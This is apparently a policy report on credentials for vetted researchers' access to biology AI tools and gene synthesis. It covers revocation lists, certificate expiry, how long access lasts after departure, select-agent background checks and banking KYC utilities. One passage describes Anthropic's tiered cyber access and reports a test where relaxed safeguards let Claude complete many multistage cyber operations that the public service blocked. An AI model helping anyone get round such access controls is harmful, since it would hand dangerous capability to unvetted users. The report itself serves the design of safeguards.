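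Researchers can lose access because the rules change, even if they have done nothing wrong. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to revoke foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by suspending access for everyone, possibly because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. A credential that recorded nationality could have let Anthropic suspend only foreign nationals, but it would also have made it easier to exclude foreign scientists in the first place.

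### How a withdrawal reaches providers

The traditional way to withdraw credentials is a **revocation list**. The issuer periodically publishes the serial numbers of the credentials it has withdrawn, and providers download the list. The list can grow large if the issuer withdraws many credentials.

With a **live query**, the provider asks the issuer about Hallam's credential when she presents it. The answer is up to date, but the issuer learns which company she is using and when.

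The **Bitstring Status List** records each credential's status as a 0 or 1. When the issuer creates Hallam's credential, it includes the address of a list and her position in it, say 48,213. The list is a signed string of at least 131,072 zeros and ones. A provider downloads the whole list and checks position 48,213. A 1 means the issuer has revoked the credential, and a 0 means it has not. A separate entry can record suspension. The issuer may see that a provider downloaded the list, but not whose credential it checked.

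The full string is 16 kilobytes, but it compresses to a few hundred bytes when the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials. Providers can therefore fetch a new copy often, and the issuer can specify how long they should keep each one before fetching another.

Hallam's privacy depends on how many people share the list. If only 2,000 researchers held credentials, she would be hidden among only 2,000 people, however long the string was. Her position is also the same at every provider, which could undo the unlinkable proofs described earlier. A provider that knows her position can keep checking it after she stops being a customer. Longley and colleagues suggest that issuers limit such monitoring by regularly reissuing credentials with new positions, for example every three months. More private methods let the holder prove that she is not on a revocation list without revealing her entry,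 but an early draft of the IETF's *Token Status List* (2024), a similar standard, notes that these methods are hard to scale.

A **short-lived credential** may not need a status check. The issuer gives Hallam a credential that lasts a few days and, if it no longer trusts her, does not issue another.

| Method | Delay before providers act | What the issuer learns | If the issuer's service is down |
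|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the next download | That a provider fetched the list | Providers can use their last copy for a while |
| Live query | Almost none | Who is using which provider, and when | Providers get no answer |
| Bitstring Status List | Until the next download | That a provider fetched the list | Providers can use their last copy for a while |
| Short-lived credential | Until it expires | When the holder renews it | Existing credentials work, but nobody can renew |

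The W3C standard also lets a body other than the credential's issuer publish the status list. A registry could vet Hallam and issue her credential, while her university controlled the list showing whether she still worked there. The university could then suspend her credential without waiting for the registry to process a report. It could also cut off a researcher it had fallen out with, so she would need a way to challenge the decision.

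### When the status service is unreachable

A provider that cannot check a credential's current status can either refuse everyone (failing closed) or admit everyone whose credential otherwise looks valid (failing open). If it fails closed, a fault in one system could stop work in thousands of laboratories. If it fails open, someone with a revoked credential can get in during the fault, and may be able to cause the fault by blocking the provider's connection to the status service.

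Chew's prototype fails closed, meaning it refuses a request unless the status information is recent. This is less disruptive if the provider saves copies of the list, because it can keep working for as long as it considers the last copy recent enough. Hallam could also supply a signed copy herself, which is called stapling, but her copy might be older than the provider would like.

The best choice depends on what Hallam wants to do. A host could reasonably accept a day-old list for an online tool at level 3 of Carter and Butchello's scale, but should wait for a current one before letting anyone download a level 4 model, because it can't get the model back. The choice is easier for a synthesis company, which can accept the order, start making the gene and hold the parcel until the service returns. The company should check the status again before shipping in any case, because the issuer might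 have revoked the credential after Hallam placed the order.

### What happened with website certificates

Website certificates have been a large-scale test of these methods. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. A browser checks it so that users don't send their passwords to an impostor. If someone steals the key, the certificate authority that issued the certificate is supposed to revoke it.

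Browsers originally relied on revocation lists, which became bulky. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), an alternative that checks a certificate's status with a live query, became a standard in 1999. According to Feisty Duck, a publisher specialising in web security, Internet Explorer did not turn it on by default until 2006, and Firefox followed in 2008. Certificate authorities were used to few queries and had spent little on their servers, which were often slow or unavailable when the traffic arrived.

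Browser makers responded by letting the browser connect anyway if no answer came, as security researcher Scott Helme explains. This made the check weakest against the people it was meant to stop, because an attacker who could intercept a user's connection to a website could often block the status query too. A stricter option required the website to supply a recent status itself. Helme writes that this option never became popular, because a site's availability would then depend on a server that its owner did not control.

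Live queries also let the certificate authority see which site someone at a given internet address was visiting. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, turned off its service on 6 August 2025. The service handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only in lists.

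In April 2025, members of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, also agreed to make certificates expire much sooner. No member voted against the change, although five issuers abstained. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as time passes. It calls relying solely on revocation "untenable". Issuers must revoke certain certificates within 24 hours but do not always do so, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

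DigiCert, a large certificate authority, gives the dates:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Some certificates already have much shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt issues them for 90 days by default and will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, according to *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Since January 2026, all its users have also been able to choose certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) presents these as a way to depend less on unreliable revocation.

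### Renewing the credential and repeating the review

Researcher credentials differ from website certificates in two ways. An AI developer with a few thousand vetted users can check each one's status properly, whereas a browser has to check many sites quickly on an ordinary person's device. And software can confirm who controls a web address in seconds, but a person has to judge whether Hallam's project is legitimate. IFP reports that a human check of a DNA customer costs $14.04, so repeating it every 47 days would cost about $109 a year. An expert review of an unusual project would presumably cost much more.

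The ballot offers a useful answer to this problem by setting separate limits on how long a certificate lasts and how long the issuer may reuse an earlier check. By 2029, an issuer will be able to reuse proof that someone controls a web address for only 10 days, down from 398, and most other information for 398 days, down from 825.

An issuer of researcher credentials could do the same. Hallam's credential might last a week, and her wallet would renew it automatically as long as the university's staff directory still listed her. The issuer would repeat the project review every year, or sooner if she changed the project, but would rarely need to repeat the identity check. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish renewal periods for their life-science programmes, so there is no industry norm to copy.

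The automatic check at renewal is essential. Without it, the issuer would re-sign last year's conclusions every week, and Hallam's unexpired credential could name an employer she had left months ago.

### Adding up the delays

The exposure window is the time between the event that should end someone's access and the moment when he actually loses it. Without expiry, it is a sum of six delays:

exposure = notice + report + decide + publish + refresh + session

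The last term is needed because a provider may check a credential only at login. Someone who is already logged in can then continue until the session ends.

Suppose Hallam's postdoc leaves the university, which has 14 days to report departures. In a second case, a thief takes Hallam's unlocked phone. All the figures are assumptions, and the last two are maximums.

| Step | Postdoc leaves | Thief takes the phone |
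|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 1 day | 2 hours |
| They report it to the issuer | 14 days | 10 minutes |
| The issuer decides | 1 day | 15 minutes |
| The issuer publishes the new status | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Providers refresh their saved copy | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Open sessions end | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| **Total** | **16 days, 12 hours, 15 minutes** | **14 hours, 35 minutes** |

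When the postdoc leaves, steps that depend on people account for about 97% of the delay. The five-minute refresh accounts for 0.02%, so faster software would barely shorten it. Reducing the reporting deadline to one day would cut the total delay to about three and a half days.

Hallam notices the theft quickly and has a strong reason to report it, so the open session makes up 82% of the delay in this case. If providers refreshed their copies only once a day, the total delay could rise to about 38 hours. Fast status updates are therefore worth having for emergencies, even though they make little difference to ordinary departures.

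Long sessions can make either case much worse. Anthropic's *Configuring session security settings* lists maximum session lengths of 1, 7, 14 and 28 days. If a provider checked credentials only at login and allowed 28-day sessions, the postdoc could keep his access for 44 days. Providers can avoid this by rechecking the credential's status during a session, at least before answering a risky request.

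Expiry limits the total delay before access ends. If the postdoc's credential lasted a week and the issuer confirmed his employment at each renewal, he would lose access within seven and a half days of leaving, counting the 12-hour session, even if nobody reported his departure. This assumes that the university had updated its staff directory before the renewal check. A one-week credential would do little to stop the thief, who could finish on the first day.

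### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic publishes more detailed rules for maintaining vetted access in computer security than in biology. In October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes Claude's restrictions on security work for approved users. The programme does not change Claude's biology safeguards, but a provider of biological AI could adopt similar controls.

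There are three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page:

| Tier | Who may apply | Maximum users | Required controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Multi-factor authentication; keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security | 75 | Phishing-resistant authentication; company accounts and devices; network controls; background checks |
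| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | 25 | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. An attacker can capture the code with a fake login page and use it immediately. Phishing-resistant methods prevent this by tying the login to the genuine site. They become mandatory for Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

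The keys are API keys, strings of characters that a customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who copies one can use it. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. From 15 December, Defense Access no longer permits static or long-lived keys. The help page has inconsistent instructions for the two higher tiers. Applicants are asked to confirm that they replace keys at least every seven days, but the setup steps require them to turn keys off.

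Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation as the replacement. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) explains that the customer's software proves its identity through a system the customer already uses, such as its cloud account, and receives a short-lived token in return. When the customer closes an account in that system, the account can't get new tokens. Nobody has to notify Anthropic, which could remove the longest delay in the postdoc's case if his old university closes his account promptly and he hasn't kept another way in.

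If an organisation exceeds the user limit for one of the higher tiers, every workspace assigned to the programme loses its special access until the number of users falls back within the limit. This gives administrators a strong reason to remove people who have left, but adding one user too many by mistake could interrupt everyone's work. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

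Losing an access tier makes a large practical difference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations. It completed 34 with Red Team Access and four with Defense Access. Without either, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. A former employee whose Red Team Access stayed active for an extra two weeks would keep a capability that the public service blocks completely, at least on tasks like these.

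## Could the US select agent clearance serve as the credential?

Some American biologists have already passed a federal background check. If AI developers and DNA synthesis companies could rely on that check, nobody would need to investigate these people again. The check is the security risk assessment (SRA), which the FBI carries out for the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme controls who in the United States may possess, use or transfer "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list that includes Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

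Two laws created the check after someone mailed anthrax spores in the autumn of 2001, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime for certain "restricted persons" to possess select agents, with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to a report by the U.S. Congress. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then required laboratories to register and the government to check everyone the laboratories gave access to. Until then, laboratories had made their own vetting arrangements, much as AI developers do now. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) reports that fewer than half of laboratories had checked the staff who handled select agents, and that fewer than 20% of state and university laboratories had done so.

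The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together. Their rules are in Title 42, Part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, with counterparts for plant diseases (Title 7, Part 331) and animal diseases (Title 9, Part 121).

### How a researcher gets cleared

Hallam could not apply on her own. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes a process that begins with her employer:

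1. Her university registers with the programme and appoints a Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance.
2. The university decides that she has a legitimate need to handle a select agent. The official enters her in the programme's online portal, which gives her an identification number that she keeps if she changes jobs.
3. She fills in a form about her background, the official signs it, and the FBI receives it with her fingerprints.
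4. FBI analysts search for anything that disqualifies her.
5. CDC or the Department of Agriculture approves or refuses her.

The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the records its analysts search. They include criminal, court and immigration records, terrorism data, the FBI's classified files, Canadian criminal records, and mental health records from the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs.

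The law bars anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses illegal drugs
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has a formal finding of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution on record
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- is a national of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless she is a permanent US resident
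- acts for such a country or for a terrorist organisation

The government may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation or working for a foreign power. Some grounds have little to do with biological weapons. For example, a scientist who has used marijuana in the past year can fail the vetting, even in a state that allows it.

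An approval lasts up to three years. The FBI monitors holders for new arrests, and the programme can cancel an approval at any time.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had a current approval and 230 institutions were registered, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's latest available annual report. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and denied 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one fell under the mental health rule. Four people appealed that year, without success.

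None of the 18 refusals was for suspected terrorism. Perhaps terrorists do not apply, universities do not put them forward, or the search fails to find them. The figures are consistent with all three explanations, so they are little evidence of how well the check works.

### The case for reusing it

The FBI can search records that no university or AI developer can see. A company that relied on the FBI's check would not have to write its own list of disqualifiers or defend it to the people it refused. Congress has already set the list, and a refused applicant has 180 days to appeal, although the government may rely on secret evidence when it reviews the case.

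The approval is already portable within the programme, because someone with access at one registered institution can get access at another without a second SRA. Few people need this. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 approvals, so at most 323 of them (3.6%) had access at more than one institution.

A DNA synthesis company would probably gain the most from reusing the clearance. If a customer ordered genes from Ebola virus, the company could ask whether she already had permission to work with the virus itself. Her answer would be directly relevant to the order, whereas it would rarely be directly relevant to a request for access to a language model.

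### How well it fits AI access

Hallam does not have an SRA because she works on seasonal influenza. The select agent list includes avian influenza virus and the reconstructed 1918 pandemic virus, but not seasonal strains. A computational biologist who designs proteins on a laptop also has no select agents to register. Neither of them could get a broader federal clearance instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent programme. The FBI assesses foreign scientists only if they are in the United States with a valid visa, which rules out most of the world's virologists.

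Even among the 8,902 holders, an approval does not show that someone is a scientist. Anyone who could get hold of a select agent needs one, and the portal's list of job categories includes cleaners, maintenance workers and shipping staff. Many of the scientists work in fields far from Hallam's. The agents institutions most often register with CDC are species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock.

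The SRA also does not establish why someone wants access. The Inspector General compared it with the investigations that federal employees undergo for positions of public trust and for top secret clearance. Both investigations included an interview and checks on the applicant's education, employment and references, none of which were part of the SRA. The SRA did search several databases that the other two did not, such as the FBI's classified files. This comparison is over twenty years old, but the programme still describes the SRA as an electronic records check.

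An SRA supports a credential's claims about identity and background, but it offers almost no evidence about whether a project is legitimate.

The programme holds better evidence on that point in each institution's registration, which must describe the work planned with each agent. Institutions must also submit any changes for approval. Of the 960 changes that needed a review in 2024, 794 added, altered or removed a description of work. An AI developer might learn more from the current description of a researcher's project than from her SRA, but the description is part of the institution's registration and she cannot take it with her.

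The approval does not carry over a gap between posts. If Hallam had one and her university ended her access when she left, she would have to submit fingerprints again and undergo a new SRA before she could handle select agents elsewhere. A credential for AI tools that worked this way would lapse between posts, when researchers need it to be portable.

### Can a company ask the government for the result?

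The 2002 Act provides no way for an outside company to look up an approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Attorney General searches the databases for the "sole purpose" of finding out whether a person falls into a disqualifying category. The Attorney General reports the result to the health secretary, who tells the registered laboratory whether the person has access. The secretary also notifies anyone who is denied access. An AI developer would be notified only if it ran a registered laboratory.

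The Privacy Act also bars the health department from disclosing the records without the person's written consent, except for purposes the Act allows. CDC's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2020) describes the "routine uses" that apply to this database. The department can share records with its own contractors, the Department of Agriculture, courts, law enforcement, and state or federal agencies that need to judge whether someone can be trusted with select agents. None of the uses described in the notice would let a private company use the records to vet a customer.

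A freedom-of-information request is unlikely to help, because the 2002 Act exempts certain select agent records from public release. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)*, which draws on agency reports from 2008 and 2009, shows that the health department claimed the exemption 20 times and the Defense Department five times.

Disclosure with Hallam's consent is more promising. She could authorise CDC in writing to confirm her approval to a named company, or request her own record and pass it on. But CDC has no service for answering such companies, and a copy of her record would be out of date as soon as her university ended her access. Her university's Responsible Official could see her current status in the portal and might be willing to confirm it. The company would then be relying on the university to vouch for her, as in Feldman and colleagues' proposal, but she would also have passed a federal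 check.

CDC might be able to open the database to companies by adding a routine use, without a new statute. When it revised the routine uses in 2020, it notified Congress and gave the public 30 days to comment. The Privacy Act requires a new routine use to be compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the records, which here was to keep track of select agents. Confirming the status of someone who has ordered a gene from a listed virus seems close to that purpose, but confirming it for a language model subscription would be harder to justify.

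### What the check would have missed in Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, worked for many years on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The SRA did not exist when the letters were posted, and it probably would not have stopped him. He had a legitimate need for anthrax and an employer that trusted him with it. The warning signs were in his psychiatric records, which a panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff later reviewed with a federal court's permission. Its 2011 report found that his long history of mental illness and disturbing behaviour should have kept him from getting a security clearance, and that the Army could have discovered this history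 by following up information it already had.

The SRA's mental health rule is much narrower than the panel's concerns. It covers only formal findings and commitments, so someone who sees a psychiatrist by choice, as Ivins did, can pass. The Inspector General describes FBI staff researching whether an applicant had entered an institution voluntarily or involuntarily.

People still dispute whether Ivins was guilty. The National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the source of the anthrax in the letters. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. The FBI had other evidence, including the hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory at night before the letters were posted, and Saathoff's panel thought the psychiatric records supported the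 FBI's conclusion. The panel's finding about his clearance matters for the design of a credential whoever sent the letters, because a man whom a fuller review would have excluded had access to anthrax for decades.

This doesn't mean AI developers should ask for psychiatric records. Very few people with a mental illness are dangerous, and scientists who feared losing their access might avoid treatment. Laboratories with the most dangerous select agents, known as Tier 1, have to assess the suitability of their staff in addition to the SRA, and keep assessing them for as long as they have access. This rule covers more than half of registered institutions. The assessments depend on supervisors and colleagues who see the person regularly. An AI developer has nobody in that position, so it has to judge users mainly by what they ask its model to do.

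### A federal card that private ports accept

The Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) is closer to what AI providers need, because it belongs to the worker. Congress required it in 2002 for people who enter secure areas of US ports and ships without an escort. The Transportation Security Administration searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records, then issues a card that normally lasts five years. A lorry driver can show the same card at ports with different private owners and keep it when he changes employer. Each port still decides whether he has a valid reason to enter.

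In 2011 GAO reported that its undercover investigators had entered ports with counterfeit cards and with genuine cards obtained by fraud, and had given false reasons for their visits. GAO concluded that the programme's controls could not provide reasonable assurance that only eligible people received cards. In 2013 it found that a trial of electronic card readers had produced unreliable results, and that the Department of Homeland Security had not shown that the cards made ports safer.

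The tests are old and the agency may have fixed some of these weaknesses, but they are still useful to anyone designing a researcher credential. A digital signature would defeat the counterfeit cards, but not the genuine ones that the investigators had obtained by fraud. For AI, the most troubling part may be the false reasons the investigators gave for their visits. Ports were supposed to judge each visitor's purpose themselves, and a federal card may have made the guards less curious about it. An AI developer that accepted a government credential could easily become just as relaxed about checking the researcher's project.

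### What would have to change

| Change | What it would allow | Who would probably have to act | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A query service for current approvals | Companies could confirm that a researcher has an SRA | CDC and the Department of Agriculture | Fewer than 9,000 people have one |
| Eligibility without a registered laboratory | Computational biologists and people like Hallam could apply | Congress | The check would still show nothing about purpose |
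| A wider investigation | Reviewers could interview applicants and verify their employment and references | Congress, with new funding | Cost, delay and intrusion into private lives |
| A new credential | Researchers could carry proof of identity, background and approved projects | Depends on the issuer | Somebody would have to build and run it |

The query service would be the easiest to set up. With the researcher's consent, it could return "current" or "not current" and the expiry date, without revealing her fingerprints or where she works. It could also withdraw access quickly, because the programme treats a termination as effective as soon as it receives the institution's notice. The service would be most useful to synthesis companies. It would help AI developers with a small group of researchers, many of whom already have employers with strong security.

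Opening the SRA to everyone would be a much larger undertaking. If 50,000 researchers applied for one to use AI tools, approving them at the programme's 2024 rate would take almost 12 years. The programme could hire more people, but a sudden rush of applications could still go badly, as it did at the programme's launch. By the deadline in November 2003, the FBI had received 9,720 applications, 41% of them with missing data or unusable fingerprints. The government had to grant provisional access to people whose checks were unfinished, and the FBI took until June 2004 to reduce the number of pending cases to about 400.

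The disqualifiers would also need review. Barring anyone with a serious conviction from access to live anthrax may be reasonable, but the same rule for access to a language model would exclude a biologist who committed fraud at nineteen and add little protection against biological weapons. The narrower automatic refusals that Feldman and colleagues propose would suit AI better.

A wider investigation would come closer to establishing purpose, but a provider can use even a very thorough check only if its rules allow it. In 2003 a senior Defense Department official asked the FBI to exempt 400 employees from the SRA because they already had security clearances. An interagency group refused because lawyers advised that the 2002 Act did not allow such an exemption. If Congress ever created a federal credential for biological AI, the law would need to state which existing checks could count towards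 it.

A new credential seems the best of the four options for most researchers. An issuer could accept a current SRA as proof of the background check if the researcher had one and agreed to share it, and use another check for everyone else. Reviewers would still examine each researcher's project separately. The scheme's operator should also measure from the start whether it stops impostors, for example by sending in fake applicants, as GAO did at the ports.

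## What does banking's experience with shared customer checks show?

Banks have spent more than a decade trying to build a shared body to vet their customers. A know-your-customer (KYC) check on a company covers who owns and controls it and how likely it is to take part in crime. A company that uses five banks goes through this check five times, usually with the same papers, and each bank pays its own staff to review them. A KYC utility is a shared service that collects the information once and supplies it to every subscribing bank. It is much like the clearinghouse proposed for biology.

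The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project* gives a reason to share checks besides saving time: criminals can exploit gaps in what each bank knows. A utility that pools only identity papers does little to close those gaps, because it doesn't record which customers a bank has come to distrust.

### The main attempts

The most successful utility is a register of banks. A correspondent bank handles payments for other banks, often abroad, and has to vet each of them as a customer. Swift runs the network that carries payment messages between banks. A Swift manager quoted by A-Team Insight counted 7,000 correspondent banks with more than a million relationships between them, so the average bank would have nearly 290 counterparts. Flanagan (2014) reported in *Swift Launches KYC Registry* that these banks had to exchange documents one pair at a time because they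 had no global standard and no central source.

Swift began work on its KYC Registry with six large banks and announced six more in July 2014, including HSBC and Deutsche Bank (Swift, 2014). All twelve agreed to supply a standard set of information about themselves, and Swift had them enter it before the registry opened in December so that it would be useful to the first outside banks to join. Membership passed 3,000 institutions within two years (Swift, 2016). WatersTechnology's *Swift Eyes Industry Standard with Open KYC Registry* later reported nearly 4,100 member banks.

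More banks have registered, but a bank can register without using the service much. In Swift's own survey, users said they spent 45% less time on average checking a counterparty.

American banks had less success with Clarient. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which settles most US securities trades, set it up with six banks in 2014, according to FinTech Futures' *DTCC sells Clarient Global and Avox to Thomson Reuters*. Thomson Reuters completed its purchase of Clarient in March 2017 and named Barclays, Credit Suisse, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and State Street among the former owners (Thomson Reuters, 2017). It already ran a commercial service with 23 institutions and more than 200,000 records.

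Clarient's owners seem to have wanted to sell. WatersTechnology's *Thomson Reuters Buys DTCC's Clarient and Avox Reference Data Arms* cites a Thomson Reuters manager as saying that DTCC and the founding banks made the approach. A-Team Insight's *Big News at Thomson Reuters with Acquisitions of Avox and Clarient* reported a rumour that DTCC no longer wanted to fund Clarient. The banks gave up owning the utility, but records were still pooled under the new owner, and Thomson Reuters (2018) reported having 400,000 of them. Barclays and J.P. Morgan had also helped found Swift's registry, so a lack of interest among large banks is unlikely to explain Clarient's sale.

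Singapore had the most ambitious plan. In a 2017 speech, *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*, Menon, the head of the country's financial regulator, described a utility that would verify customers' identities, collect and validate their documents, and screen the customers against sanctions lists and blacklists. He hoped to have it in place the next year. Instead, in *Singapore FinTech* (2018), he announced a pause because the utility for corporate customers was going to cost more than it would save the banks, though he gave no figures. A year later he told reporters that the regulator was "taking another crack at it", according to East & Partners' *BIS and MAS to work on centralised know-your-customer project*.

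Singapore had much more success with checks on individuals. Its government runs MyInfo, a service that lets people give banks access to information public agencies already hold about them. In a pilot with several banks, it cut application times by as much as 80%. By November 2018 more than 20 financial institutions were using it, and Menon considered the problem of checking individuals "substantially solved".

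Six Nordic banks, Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank, founded the venture later called Invidem. The European Commission cleared it under merger rules in *Case M.8934* (2019) and described its task as gathering, validating and supplying the information that anti-money-laundering laws require. In *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019), Swedbank said the service would launch in 2020 for large and medium-sized companies. The venture had 20 staff at that stage, and its interim chief executive told WealthBriefingAsia that the staff would do part of the validation by hand.

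Invidem opened in September 2021. *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*, from The Paypers, reported that Indecap Fonder became its first client from outside its owners the following April. Indecap Fonder is a fund manager owned mostly by Swedish savings banks. It is unclear whether Invidem later won enough clients to cover its costs, so its experience is weak evidence of either success or failure.

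Since 2016, India has required banks and other financial firms to file their customers' KYC records with a central registry, which gives each customer a number that another firm can use to retrieve the record. Making this compulsory solves the problem of attracting members, but it also means that participation is poor evidence that banks trust the records.

### Documents, facts and judgements

Suppose a Danish shipping company applies to several banks. A utility could pass on a document, such as a copy of the company's entry in the company register. It could check who owns the company and pass on a verified fact, such as that Anna Holm owns 40% of it. Or it could pass on a risk judgement, such as that the company is a safe customer.

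A bank that receives only the document still has to check and interpret it. Accepting the utility's judgement leaves the bank with almost nothing to do, but requires it to trust the utility much more. Banks can also reasonably disagree about the judgement. One with long experience of shipping might accept the company, while a small savings bank might decline it on the same facts.

Standard Chartered's *How to make onboarding new Customers simpler, faster and better* (2019) similarly separates identity checks from risk assessment. Every bank takes much the same steps to establish who a customer is, so the paper recommends starting with those steps. It treats a common way of assessing risk as a more complex challenge for later. Standard Chartered helped develop Swift's registry, so it has some interest in promoting shared utilities with a limited scope.

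| Scheme | What banks share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Swift KYC Registry | Documents and standard answers about member banks | Nearly 4,100 banks registered, according to WatersTechnology |
| Clarient | Documents and client records | Sale to Thomson Reuters in 2017; record-sharing continued |
| MyInfo | Facts that government agencies hold | More than 20 financial institutions used it by late 2018 |
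| India's registry | Customer records and identity documents | In use; the law requires banks to take part |
| Invidem | Validated facts about companies | Opened in 2021; later outcome unclear |
| Singapore's corporate utility | Documents, identity facts and sanctions screening | Stopped before launch |

The table is consistent with the idea that documents and facts are easier to share than judgements, but it cannot prove it, because none of these schemes tried to make the final decision for the banks. Singapore's utility came closest, because it included screening, which requires some judgement about whether a customer is really the person on a list. But its backers cited money and the breadth of the design as their reasons for stopping, and did not single out screening.

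Another advantage of Swift's registry is that its members are both the customers and the banks doing the checking. Each bank saves time when it looks up others and when others look it up, so it has two reasons to keep its entry complete. In the other utilities, companies supply the information and banks use it. Biology would resemble those utilities, since Hallam will never need to vet OpenAI.

### Why sharing was hard to pay for

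The evidence best supports a combination of two common explanations, different standards and the cost of integration. BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage* reports an interview in which Invidem's chief executive said that each bank asked its KYC questions in its own way. Vixio's *KYC Utilities* described standardising the Nordic banks' data as costly and difficult. In Singapore, the banks concluded in their own review of the project that "widely divergent" needs had made the process longer and more complicated, according to Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders' "widely divergent" needs were a challenge for halted KYC project*.

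Differences of this kind make it expensive to connect each bank's computers to the common system. IBS Intelligence's *The rise of the KYC Utility* (2019) reports from the same review that integration would have accounted for more than a third of the project's costs. Its author, who runs a company that sells KYC software, blames an inflexible design, an explanation that suits his business. But the figure comes from the banks, and it is consistent with Menon's account. Menon also said that the banks had made good progress in aligning their procedures, so the differences could be overcome, but doing so cost too much.

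Forecasts of savings were a poor guide to this. KPMG tested a prototype with three banks in Singapore, and its paper *Could blockchain be the foundation of a viable KYC utility?* (2018) estimated savings of 25–50%. That prototype was a separate project, but the estimate shows how attractive a utility can look before anyone pays to connect it to real banks.

Uncertain demand probably mattered as well. Seven months after opening, Invidem had one client that was not also an owner. Standard Chartered points out that banks that have already paid for their own digital systems have less to gain from a shared one. This would reduce demand even if all the banks agreed that sharing was a good idea.

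Outdated data is a serious problem for a working utility, but it cannot have stopped Singapore's, which never opened. Central bankers worried about it early. FirstRand Bank's *Comments on BIS Consultative Report on Correspondent Banking* (2015) quotes a draft recommendation that supported utilities only if they held a minimum set of accurate and up-to-date information. Meeting that condition takes a lot of work. Before it bought Clarient, Thomson Reuters was adding or refreshing about 2,000 clients a month. If each client had one record, going through all 200,000 records at that pace would have taken more than eight years.

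The remaining explanation is that banks could not hand over their legal duties. Fenergo's *KYC Utilities*, a software vendor's blog post, argues that a bank remains liable for what a utility tells it and has to check the information again. If so, the bank pays for the same check twice, which reduces the saving. Legal uncertainty seems a less likely cause in Singapore, where the regulator was promoting the project. Swift's registry also grew while its members kept their duties, so a utility that only supplies information can survive this problem.

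### How far the comparison holds for researchers

A common body for biology would have far fewer customers over whom to spread its costs. Each application that a researcher avoids saves one check, so the yearly saving for providers is roughly:

net saving = *N* × (*k* − 1) × *c* − *F*

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *k* is the number of providers each one uses, *c* is the cost of a check and *F* is the fixed cost of running the common body. If each researcher uses three providers and the body costs $1 million a year, the scheme would need about 35,600 researchers a year to break even at IFP's $14.04 for a human check. At $1.18 for an AI-assisted check, it would need about 424,000. If an expert's review of an unusual project cost $200, about 2,500 researchers would be enough.

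So the checks that are easiest to share save the least money. Sharing project reviews would save more, but these reviews depend on judgement, and none of the bank utilities pooled the final judgement. An issuer that makes separate claims can partly avoid this problem by leaving out a verdict. For example, it could state that the biosafety committee approved work with influenza A on 4 March and that the reviewer confirmed this with the biosafety officer. Different providers could then use that information in different ways.

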